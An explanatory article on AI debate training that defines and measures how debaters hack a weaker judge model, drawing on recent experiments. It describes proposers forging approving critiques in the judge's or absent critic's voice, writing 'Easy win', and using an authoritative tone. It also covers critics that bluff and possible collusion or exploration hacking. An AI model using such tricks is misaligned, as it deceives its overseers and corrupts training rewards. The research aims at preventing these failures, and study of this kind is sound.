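# Preventing reward hacking of the judge in AI debate

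## How debate training turns a judge's verdict into a reward

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about an answer in front of a judge, which may be a person or another model, and the judge decides who wins. In debate training, the verdict is also the reward the models learn from. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Language models were then too weak to hold a debate, as Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* recounts, so the proposal relied on theoretical arguments and a toy experiment. Researchers have since trained capable language models this way and have found that judges make mistakes, which a model trained on their verdicts can learn to exploit.

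### Learning from a verdict

A language model writes by sampling, so it can answer the same question differently each time. In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Training repeats this over many questions. The reward is the only information about the task that the model receives during training, so the scoring procedure largely determines what the model learns.

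A program can score some tasks, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. Many other tasks allow no such check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give writing quality and open-ended research as examples in their post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They add that tests miss part of what makes code good, since it should be maintainable as well as functional. People could grade such work, but a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far too many for a person to grade quickly.

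Developers therefore often let a second model do the grading. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that training in hard-to-check areas already relies substantially on expert labels and model ratings. A common variant gives the judge a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes growing interest in rubrics for tasks with no single correct answer. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini 3 Flash judge scored answers against about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt, and the judging for 50 training steps cost only about $12.

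Training on a model's judgments is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Debate training is a form of RLAIF when the judge is a model. It differs from other forms in that the judge reads a debate before giving a verdict.

### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks the winner, and each agent learns to maximise its own chance of winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent gains what the other loses. The agents can be two copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself. The strongest Go programs also use this method, called self-play.

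"AI safety via debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without listing every consideration for and against the two places. If both players are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about the lines they chose not to pursue.

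Both agents may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and neither is rewarded for deception itself. Whether honesty is the better strategy depends on what the paper calls its central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The authors hoped that, if this claim holds, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hoped that self-play would find something close to such an equilibrium. They said explicitly that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

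A refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one, so judges must be able to assess the last step of an argument even when they could not answer the original question. Irving and colleagues listed several ways this could fail. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. A debate may depend on concepts the judge doesn't know. Some questions require weighing many strands of evidence together, while a debate follows only one. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate in practice, but they leave open whether people are above that threshold. Debate also needs the two debaters to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might lie in ways its opponent cannot expose.

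In the toy experiment, two agents saw the full image of a handwritten digit and argued for different labels, one true and one false, by taking turns revealing pixels to a small image classifier that acted as judge. Given six random pixels, the judge classified 59.4% of images correctly. When the two agents chose the six pixels, the honest agent won on 88.9% of images. The agents found their moves by search instead of training, so the result concerns near-optimal play. The game was also very simple, and neither agent could lie about the pixels it revealed.

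Human judges are slow and expensive, so *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) suggested training models to predict human verdicts and letting those models judge most debates. Current experiments generally use an off-the-shelf language model as the judge instead.

### One debate, turn by turn

Recent training experiments mostly use a version of debate in which only one debater, the proposer, offers an answer. The other, the critic, attacks the answer, and the judge decides whether it is correct. Papers often call the two debaters Alice and Bob. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays both roles under different prompts. The model reasons privately before each turn, and the opponent and the judge see only the text it then writes.

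One of their transcripts shows the full sequence. The problem is to find r + s, where y = ¾x, xʸ = yˣ, and r/s is x + y in lowest terms.

1. **Proposal.** The proposer takes logarithms, substitutes for y and obtains x = (4/3)⁴ = 256/81 and y = (4/3)³ = 64/27. The sum is 448/81, which has no common factor, so the answer is 448 + 81 = 529.
2. **Critique.** The critic names no error. It urges the judge to look closely at a derivative in the solution and at the conclusions the proposer drew from it.
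3. **Rebuttal.** The proposer replies that the derivative is standard and correct, and calls the criticism baseless.
4. **Verdict.** The judge finds that the critique offers no valid challenge to the calculation and rules for the proposer.

The answer is indeed 529. The critique has almost no substance, but Kenton and colleagues request something very similar in one of their two critic prompts. Under that prompt, a critic that cannot find a mistake should avoid conceding and direct the judge to the part most in need of checking.

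In another of their transcripts, the critic caught an error. The proposer had to minimise an expression and took the smallest value that satisfied a necessary condition, without checking that the value could occur. The critic pointed out that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, but the problem requires three. The judge worked through the algebra, agreed, and ruled against the proposer. This debate had no rebuttal, which is an optional third turn that many experiments leave out.

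However many turns the debate has, the judge is instructed to decide whether the proposer's original final answer is correct, regardless of who argued better.

### From votes to a reward

Kenton and colleagues sample the judge eight times on each debate. The judge is itself a language model, so its eight verdicts can differ. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the remainder. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer:

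- proposer's reward = 6/8 = 0.75
- critic's reward = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

A single vote would give one side the full reward and the other none. Averaging eight votes makes the reward smoother, so a solution that convinces the judge most of the time gets a higher reward than one that convinces it half the time.

Before any penalties for bad formatting or excessive length, the two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. It is equivalent to a zero-sum game, because subtracting one half from each reward makes them add up to 0 without changing the best strategies. For example, 0.75 and 0.25 become +0.25 and −0.25.

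Suppose the proposer then writes a second solution to the same question and wins only two votes. That solution earns 0.25, so training moves the model towards solutions like the first and away from solutions like the second. This update doesn't depend on the true answer. If the first solution was wrong and the second right, the model is trained in the wrong direction, and nothing in the training signal reveals the error.

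The procedure trains all the turns of a debate together. For each question, it picks one turn at random, generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues the debate from each version until the judge gives a verdict. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update. In a debate with one solution and one critique, roughly half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. A rebuttal receives the same reward as the solution it defends.

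### What happens after training

Once training ends, the debate is no longer necessary. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that the agents can stop as soon as they have stated their answers, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first turn. The critique and rebuttal exist to make the reward more accurate, so the finished model doesn't need to generate them for users.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case as strongly as possible whatever its merits. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the proposer's first turn is correct and aligned. This is a more modest aim than the 2018 hope that both debaters would be honest. It also determines what to measure. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, treats proposer accuracy as the final metric, meaning the share of the proposer's answers that are correct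 according to a check the judge never sees. The judge's accuracy matters mainly because it affects the proposer's.

### A weaker judge that does not change

The judge in these experiments is usually less capable than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. On its own, the smaller model solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The gap is deliberate, because debate is supposed to help a supervisor who knows less than the system being supervised. That supervisor might be a person, or it might be a model from the previous generation, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use when training future systems. The experiments imitate human supervision imperfectly, because two models from one family have similar architectures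 and training data, while a person judging a superhuman system could fail in quite different ways.

The judge is also usually frozen, so training updates only the debaters. Correcting the judge during training would require knowing which verdicts were right, and debate is of most interest where nobody knows. Irving and colleagues froze the judge in their digit experiment for this reason, writing that training it together with the debaters would assume the knowledge of the truth that debate should make unnecessary. The drawback is that the debaters face the same judge, with the same blind spots, throughout training.

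### Training and one-off debates

Much of the published work on AI debate does not train models on verdicts. Two models debate once, a judge reads the transcript, and researchers measure whether the judge chooses correctly more often than without the debate. Quanta Magazine reports a 2024 experiment by Anthropic researchers in which model judges answered questions about a story correctly 76% of the time after a debate between persuasive models and 54% of the time without one. More recent results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly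 missed statistical significance.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters to win but measured success by the judge's accuracy. The debaters argued for assigned answers, half of them wrong, so the experiment could not show whether training improves a model's own answers.

Results from one-off debates carry over to training only in part, because they show how well a judge evaluates debaters that haven't learned from its verdicts. During training, debaters learn from many thousands of verdicts, and by the end their arguments may be very different from those at the start. A judge that does well in a one-off debate therefore provides a useful reward at the beginning of training, but the one-off result doesn't show how long that reward will stay useful.

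### The two comparisons

Experiments often compare debate training with two other conditions. One is the single-player baseline, which has no critic. The proposer answers, the judge reads only the answer, and the reward is the share of favourable votes. This is ordinary RLAIF, and debate must improve on it to show a benefit. Some papers call this baseline consultancy, but others use that name only for one-off exchanges in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer.

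Verifiable-reward training removes the judge as well. A program compares the proposer's final answer with the known solution and pays 1 or 0. Since this reward contains no judging errors, researchers treat the result as an approximate upper bound on what training with a judge could achieve. Kenton and colleagues use the two conditions to express the benefit of debate as a share of the gap between them:

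gap recovered = (debate − baseline) / (verifiable reward − baseline)

where each term is the peak proposer accuracy under that form of training. With invented figures of 70% for the baseline, 80% for verifiable rewards and 74% for debate, debate would recover 40% of the gap. Peaks make a fairer comparison here than accuracy at a given training step, because debate learns more slowly. Half of its batch goes to the critic, and Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable.

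The upper bound and proposer accuracy require questions with known answers, so the experiments use mathematics, code and similar tasks. In practice, nobody would need debate for these tasks, because they could train on the answers directly. In the debate and baseline conditions, the researchers withhold the answers from training and use them only for measurement. The check covers only the final answer, so a proposer that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

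## What counts as hacking the judge

A debater hacks the judge when it raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Over a training run, the debater's reward rises while agreement between the verdicts and the truth falls. This is a special case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on an imperfect measure of a goal while doing badly on the goal itself. As a simple working definition, Kenton and colleagues count a decline in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over training as reward hacking. The MCC measures the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance.

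Errors alone do not make a judge hackable. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer with one fixed probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and every wrong answer with another, the false-positive rate (FPR), whatever the wording. If a is the proposer's accuracy, then

share accepted = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses this equation to show that any change in a moves the share accepted by TPR − FPR times as much. The paper is about choosing judges for comparing models, but in debate training the share accepted is also the proposer's reward. With a TPR of 0.86 and an FPR of 0.33, ten more right answers in a hundred lead to about five more acceptances. This is a weaker signal than a perfect judge would give, but as long as the error rates stay fixed, the proposer can increase its reward only by being right more often. Real judges' errors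 also depend on wording, layout and tone, so a model can learn to write in ways that cause errors in its favour. A model hacks the judge when it changes the judge's error rates in this way during training.

For this reason, researchers measure hacking from the judge's starting point. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, track known tricks, such as answering with nothing but the words "Thought process:". They record an exploitation event when wrong answers that use a trick and win acceptance rise by at least 5 percentage points, as a share of all answers, above the level at step 0. The rise must hold at two consecutive evaluations. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, uses a "fooled fraction":

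fooled fraction = (FPR now − FPR at start) / (1 − FPR at start)

It is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them.

### What the formal definitions add

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the imperfect reward that training actually uses. In debate training the judge's votes are the proxy and correctness is the true reward. Write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π, meaning a model's way of behaving. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies exists for which

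J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy is hackable if a change of behaviour could raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner would prefer the reverse. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking.

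Unhackable proxies are very rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Language models act at random because they sample their words. So in principle, almost any judge that sometimes errs is hackable, and a developer can know this before training begins.

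The definition does not address whether training will find the harmful change. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition is also symmetric, so a behaviour with excellent true results and a low proxy score makes a pair hackable too, although training on the proxy would be unlikely to find that behaviour.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define hacking as something that happens to a particular trained model. They start from a base policy, which in debate training would be the reference model. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. This excludes absurd cases, such as a proxy that is simply the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking then occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy on the true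 reward:

J_true(π) < J_true(π_base)

In their traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as people drive normally. A system trained to maximize it learned to block motorway on-ramps, so traffic already on the road moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

In debate, their correlation is the same as judge MCC if the verdict and the truth are each recorded as 0 or 1. A judge that does well on the reference model's debates therefore meets their condition for a reasonable proxy, and training is a test of whether the correlation persists.

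The threshold in *Correlated Proxies*, however, is lenient for debate training, because it counts a model as hacking only once it is worse than it was at the start of training. Suppose proposer accuracy climbs from 66% to 73% and then slides to 70% while the judge accepts more and more wrong answers. Under this threshold the run contains no hacking, since accuracy is still above 66%, but it does under a measure of how often the judge's verdicts match the truth. The agreement measure is more useful for debate training, where the aim is to notice the judge failing before all the gains are lost.

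### Two directions

Neither formal definition distinguishes hacking by the proposer, who gains when the judge accepts a wrong answer, from hacking by the critic, who gains when the judge rejects a right one. Experiments have produced both kinds.

The figures below are illustrative. A proposer gives 1,000 answers, 700 of them correct, and the judge votes once on each. A correct answer is a true positive (TP) if the judge accepts it and a false negative (FN) if the judge rejects it. A wrong answer is a false positive (FP) if accepted and a true negative (TN) if rejected.

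| | Before training | Proposer hacking | Critic hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 600 | 680 | 200 |
| FN | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| TN | 200 | 60 | 290 |
| FP | 100 | 240 | 10 |
| Proposer's average reward | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Critic's average reward | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
| Right answers rejected | 14% | 3% | 71% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 33% | 80% | 3% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 74% | 49% |
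| TPR − FPR | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Judge MCC | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The formula for judge MCC is

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Before training, this gives (600 × 200 − 100 × 100) / √(700 × 700 × 300 × 300) = 110,000 / 210,000, or about 0.52.

Judge MCC falls by almost the same amount in the two hacked columns, but the judge fails in opposite ways. In one column it accepts four out of five wrong answers, and in the other it rejects most of the right ones. The fall from 0.52 to 0.28 is therefore not enough to tell which debater to restrain.

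The consequences also differ, because the proposer's tricks reach users directly, while the critic's stay in training and do damage through the reward. In the critic-hacking column, a right answer wins 29% of the time and a wrong one 3%, so being right still improves the chance of winning, though much less than before.

Both debaters can also hack the judge at once. Suppose the judge comes to accept 200 of the 300 wrong answers and to reject 200 of the 700 right ones. The proposer's average reward is still 0.70, but MCC has dropped to about 0.05. The rising reward in the definition must therefore be measured for one debater against a fixed opponent. Kenton and colleagues note that their own reward curves could look stable while both debaters were still changing, so they checked by playing debaters from one stage of training against opponents from slightly earlier and later stages.

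### Comparing the measures

*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) shows that MCC is high only when a classifier does well on all four counts, while accuracy can be misleadingly high on imbalanced data. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC partly because it reflects hacking in either direction.

Its weakness in training is that it also depends on how often the proposer is right. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the relation, where b is the share of answers the judge accepts:

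MCC = √(a(1 − a) / (b(1 − b))) × (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the judge's two error rates stay at their values from before training while the proposer improves from 70% to 90% correct. The proposer's reward rises from 0.70 to about 0.80 and measured agreement (MCC) falls from 0.52 to about 0.40, even though the proposer has not exploited the judge. This effect is unlikely to explain the baseline result of Kenton and colleagues, where the proposer's accuracy fell as its reward rose, but it could be mistaken for hacking in a run where accuracy is rising.

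Collot and colleagues recommend TPR − FPR, known as Youden's J, because the share of right answers does not affect it. They also recommend balanced accuracy, which carries the same information on a scale from 0 to 1. Chicco and colleagues generally prefer MCC, but they accept that no single figure is as informative as the four confusion-matrix counts together. In debate training, it is better to report the two error rates separately, because they show both how much worse the judge has become and whether it is accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones.

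Each measure on its own misses one kind of hacking. The rate of rejecting correct answers rises from 14% to 71% when the critic hacks, but falls to 3% when the proposer does. Wang's fooled fraction is 0.70 when the proposer hacks, but negative when the critic does.

Proposer accuracy is the final metric, but it is a poor way to detect hacking. It is 70% in all three columns of the example, and it can also stay flat for reasons unrelated to the judge. Wang trained small models on grade-school mathematics with a judge providing the reward, then repeated the training with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 5.4 percentage points with the true answers, so the judge was the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5-billion-parameter model gained only 2.2 points, which was within the noise, so its flat accuracy under the judge was not evidence of hacking.

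A rise in accuracy can also be misleading. After 50 steps of training against a 3-billion-parameter judge, the accuracy of the larger model's sampled answers rose by 23 percentage points. When Wang had the model always write its most probable next token, the gain was only 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Training had mostly made the model more consistent in giving the answers it already tended to give.

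An audit compares the judge's pass rate with a check that the judge never sees. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, calls this check a hidden anchor. Zhou trained a model to satisfy its own judgments of its answers, in a format that left little room for reasoning. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The difference between pass rate and accuracy is the judge–truth gap:

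gap = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR

where FNR is the share of right answers the judge rejects. A large gap is strong evidence of a credulous judge, but a small one is weak evidence of a good judge, because the two kinds of error cancel. In the example the gap is zero before training, despite 200 wrong verdicts, and it is zero again when both debaters hack. Proposer hacking raises it to 0.22 and critic hacking lowers it to −0.49. An audit of a debate therefore needs the separate error rates as well.

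Hidden checks also make errors. Lyu and colleagues compared theirs with a blind reading of 200 responses, and the two disagreed on five, all correct answers that lacked the expected box around the result. In runs where the answer format had drifted, Wang examined 300 answers that judges had accepted but the checker had marked wrong, and found that the checker had misread 17. Such errors make a judge look more hacked than it is. The larger limitation is that without known answers, as Kenton and colleagues point out, developers cannot tell when hacking begins or which stage of training to keep.

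### Hard cases

The proposer is rewarded for persuading the judge, and it can do this by arguing clearly for a right answer. Kenton and colleagues instruct the proposer to make its reasoning "exceptionally legible, robust, and easy for the judge to follow". If clearer writing led the judge to accept 80 of the 100 right answers it rejects in the example, and changed nothing else, the proposer's reward would rise to 0.78 and MCC to 0.71. This is not judge hacking, because the judge's verdicts would agree with the truth more often. A confident tone is more doubtful, because it may make both right and wrong answers more persuasive. In the proposer-hacking column, the judge accepts 80 more right answers than before, but also 140 more wrong ones. One useful test is whether the same technique would work about as well for a wrong answer, in which case the gain comes from the judge's weakness.

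Suppose a critic invents a flaw in an answer that is wrong for some other reason, and the judge believes the critic and correctly rejects the answer. Whether this is hacking depends on whether hacking is defined by acts or outcomes. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses an act-based definition. Under it, an agent that copies hard-coded answers from a file has hacked even if its program turns out to be correct. Judge hacking, as defined here, concerns outcomes, so a single lucky bluff does not count. But the verdict rewards bluffing, and the critic will also invent flaws in right answers. In the critic-hacking column, the judge correctly rejects 90 more wrong answers than before and wrongly rejects 400 more right ones. The habit of bluffing is therefore judge hacking, even though some of the debates end with the correct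 verdict.

A debater can hack the judge using only true statements. Suppose a critic accurately points out that a solution skips a step, and the judge rejects the solution because of the gap even though the final answer is right. The judge is supposed to rule only on the final answer, so the critic has won through the judge's error. A policy of winning this way is judge hacking. A slanted but true remark falls outside the definition if it leaves the verdict correct and misleads the judge only about something else, though it may still be a reason to distrust the debater.

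Sometimes a false argument wins because exposing it would take more time or skill than the critic has. This is called obfuscation. It fits the definition of hacking even if the judge reasoned sensibly about everything in front of it, because the proposer earns reward from a wrong verdict, and training will reinforce whatever made the argument hard to refute. It is worth naming separately because it needs a different remedy. A more careful judge may not help if nobody shows it the flaw, but different debate rules might. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a standard that doesn't depend on whether the judge was at fault: a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium of the game leads the answering debater to be right on almost all questions. A debater may also create confusion without a particular lie to protect. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019)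 suggests that a losing player might deliberately complicate the debate to make the result more random.

Debaters can cooperate without hacking the judge. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a collaborative form of debate in which both sides try to reduce uncertainty about the true answer by supplying missing evidence and checking each other's claims. If this makes verdicts more accurate, it doesn't exploit the judge. Cooperation counts as hacking when the debaters collude to deceive the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists collusion as a limitation of simple debate, since advanced agents might work together in this way.

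Constant-sum rewards remove the obvious motive for the debaters to collude, since they cannot both gain from a wrong verdict. The motive returns if the rewards stop being constant-sum, for instance if designers reward both debaters for appearing honest. Irving and colleagues considered that change and thought it would probably make matters worse. A critic could also hold back for reasons unrelated to its reward. The proposer would then win with wrong answers, and the four counts would look the same as if the proposer had hacked the judge, so only the transcripts could show that the critic had stopped trying.

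## An opposing critic as a check on the proposer

A judge that reads only the proposer's answer must notice every error unaided. Debate adds a second model that gains by pointing out errors. Kenton and colleagues trained models with and without such a critic and found much less judge hacking with the critic. However, they trained the models in the two conditions at different speeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the critic.

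### The argument for a critic

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A wrong answer has a flaw somewhere in the solution that supports it.
2. The critic can find the flaw.
3. The judge can confirm the flaw once the critic points to it.
4. The reward pays the critic for pointing to it.
5. So the proposer earns most by giving right answers.

Irving and colleagues express the change in logical notation. Write q for the question, x for the proposer's solution, y for the critique and H for the judge's verdict. Without a critic, the proposer wins if

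∃x H(q, x)

meaning that some solution exists which the judge accepts. With a critic, it wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

meaning that some solution exists which the judge accepts whatever the critic replies. A trick that works on the judge alone satisfies the first formula, but it fails the second if any critique exposes it.

Real critics and judges make mistakes, so a rough model with probabilities is also useful. Suppose the critic finds the flaw in a wrong answer with probability f, and the judge confirms a real flaw with probability c. Suppose also that the critic talks the judge out of accepting a right answer with probability s. In all other cases the judge rules as it would have done alone. Then

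gain from being right = TPR × (1 − s) − FPR × (1 − f × c)

The judge in the proposer-hacking example accepts 97% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, so without a critic, a right answer earns only 0.17 more than a wrong one. With a critic, and with f and c both at 0.8 and s at 0.1, the difference rises to 0.59. The critic also reduces the gain from tricking the judge. Raising the judge's false-positive rate from 33% to 80% adds 0.47 to the reward for a wrong answer without a critic, and 0.17 with one.

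Each premise can fail. In mathematics, a wrong final answer implies a false or unsupported step, provided the solution shows its steps, but a bare answer gives the critic much less to attack. On questions of taste or judgement, there may be no flaw that everyone would recognise, and Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones. A right answer can also rest on a flawed solution, so confirming a flaw doesn't establish that the answer is wrong. The judge has to rule on the final answer and may have to solve the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues point out that this is much harder than checking one step and removes some of the advantage debate has in theory.

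Using one model for both roles makes the two sides about equally capable, but the critic may still be unable to find the flaw in a wrong answer, because some errors are far easier to create than to locate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training. One of its key assumptions is that there are no obfuscated arguments, meaning arguments whose flaws are this hard to find. If the critic misses the flaw, the verdict depends on the judge's own reading, and training then favours wrong answers whose errors are hard to find. In the rough model, if the critic never finds a flaw but still bluffs successfully against one right answer in ten, the gain from being right falls to 0.07, which is lower than with no critic.

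The judge has to accept real flaws and reject invented ones. The critic has no effect if the judge dismisses every critique, while a judge that believes every critique rejects right and wrong answers alike. If s rises to 0.6 in the example, the gain from being right falls to 0.10, even though the critic still finds most real errors. Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, noting that a claimed flaw may itself be flawed and that someone must then show this to the judge. A rebuttal gives the proposer a chance to do so.

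Because the reward is constant-sum, the critic gains from every vote the proposer loses. In the experiment, this incentive outweighed the critic's instructions. One of the two critic prompts told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded, but by late in training it rarely did so under either prompt. A critic might still deliberately avoid trying a well-rewarded strategy, such as a good counterargument, so that training will not reinforce it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. In their post about the study, Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They rely on starting from models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

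Even if all four premises hold, the proposer must be able to find right answers. Lyu and colleagues trained models without a critic and compared runs on easy and hard problems. In 7 of 12 matched pairs, the model learned a trick on the hard problems, and it never learned one on the easy problems. On a hard problem, an attempt that uses the trick is often the only one in its group that earns a reward, so the training algorithm reinforces it strongly. A critic is therefore most needed on problems the proposer cannot yet solve.

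### The experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained on half of a private set of competition problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination and tested on the other half. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker, frozen Flash Lite model was the judge. During training, they picked a turn at random for each problem, so every batch trained both roles. The critic read the problem and the proposer's visible solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The main comparison had no rebuttal.

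The single-player baseline had three runs with different random seeds. The debate condition had four, one for each word limit and one with a different critic prompt. Verifiable-reward training had one run.

### How the baseline hacked the judge

In the baseline, the proposer's reward kept rising while judge MCC fell steadily. Proposer accuracy rose at first, peaked early and then declined.

The proposer's most common trick was to impersonate the judge or the absent critic in its solution, adding commentary that said the work was correct. About 90% of its outputs did this by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on unproved shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge checked less. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it often just repeated the proposer's steps.

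In one transcript, the problem is to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters that remain after lunch. Nine numbered letters arrive in order during the day, each going on top of a pile, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch. Any selection of letters 1 to 7 may still be in the pile. Letter 9 may already have been typed, or the secretary may type it at any point among the others, so there are 704 possible orders. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answered 2⁷ = 128.

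The proposer then reviewed its own argument in the voices of an imaginary Bob, who found no flaw, and an imaginary judge, who followed each step and approved. It added "Easy win." The real judge repeated the reasoning and accepted the answer. A real critic could have exposed the error in one sentence by pointing out that letter 9 might have been typed before lunch.

The prompts may have encouraged this trick. In the baseline, the judge's instructions describe a debate between Alice and Bob in which Bob is absent but wins if Alice's answer is wrong. The proposer could exploit this by writing Bob's missing opinion itself. A forged critique is much less useful in a debate, where the real one appears straight after the solution. An ordinary grading prompt would not mention an absent opponent, so this baseline may have been easier to hack than typical RLAIF.

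### What changed with a critic

With a critic, judge MCC stayed stable for much longer, and proposer accuracy remained near its peak instead of falling. The judge kept working through solutions step by step. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but Kenton and colleagues did not find the baseline's other tricks in its late solutions. The critic often pointed out steps the proposer had really skipped, though it also learned to bluff.

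| Training | Runs | Peak proposer accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player baseline | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Using the unrounded peaks, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, but that is only two more correct answers per hundred. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

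In their matches between debaters from nearby stages of training, the critic improved for roughly the first 25% of training and the proposer for about the first 40%, which is also when accuracy levelled off. After that, the matches showed no consistent progress and no clear cycling between strategies. This is consistent with the game having stabilised, although the matches did not test opponents from distant stages.

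Why debate raised the peak is unknown. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge that stays accurate lets the proposer learn mathematics for longer before it starts learning persuasion.

### Weaker judges, misleading prompts and less data

Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, so it may often have reached the right verdict without help from the critic. To make the judge depend more on the debate, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than 50 words. With this weakened judge, MCC held up best in debates with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with no critic. Proposer accuracy followed the same order. With the normal judge, a rebuttal had shown no benefit in early tests.

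The weakened judge with a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. Its MCC started lower but declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that how fast a judge deteriorates may matter more than its initial accuracy. This agrees with the earlier point that a judge with constant error rates gives a weak signal but cannot be hacked. The judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal, even though the proposer's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic.

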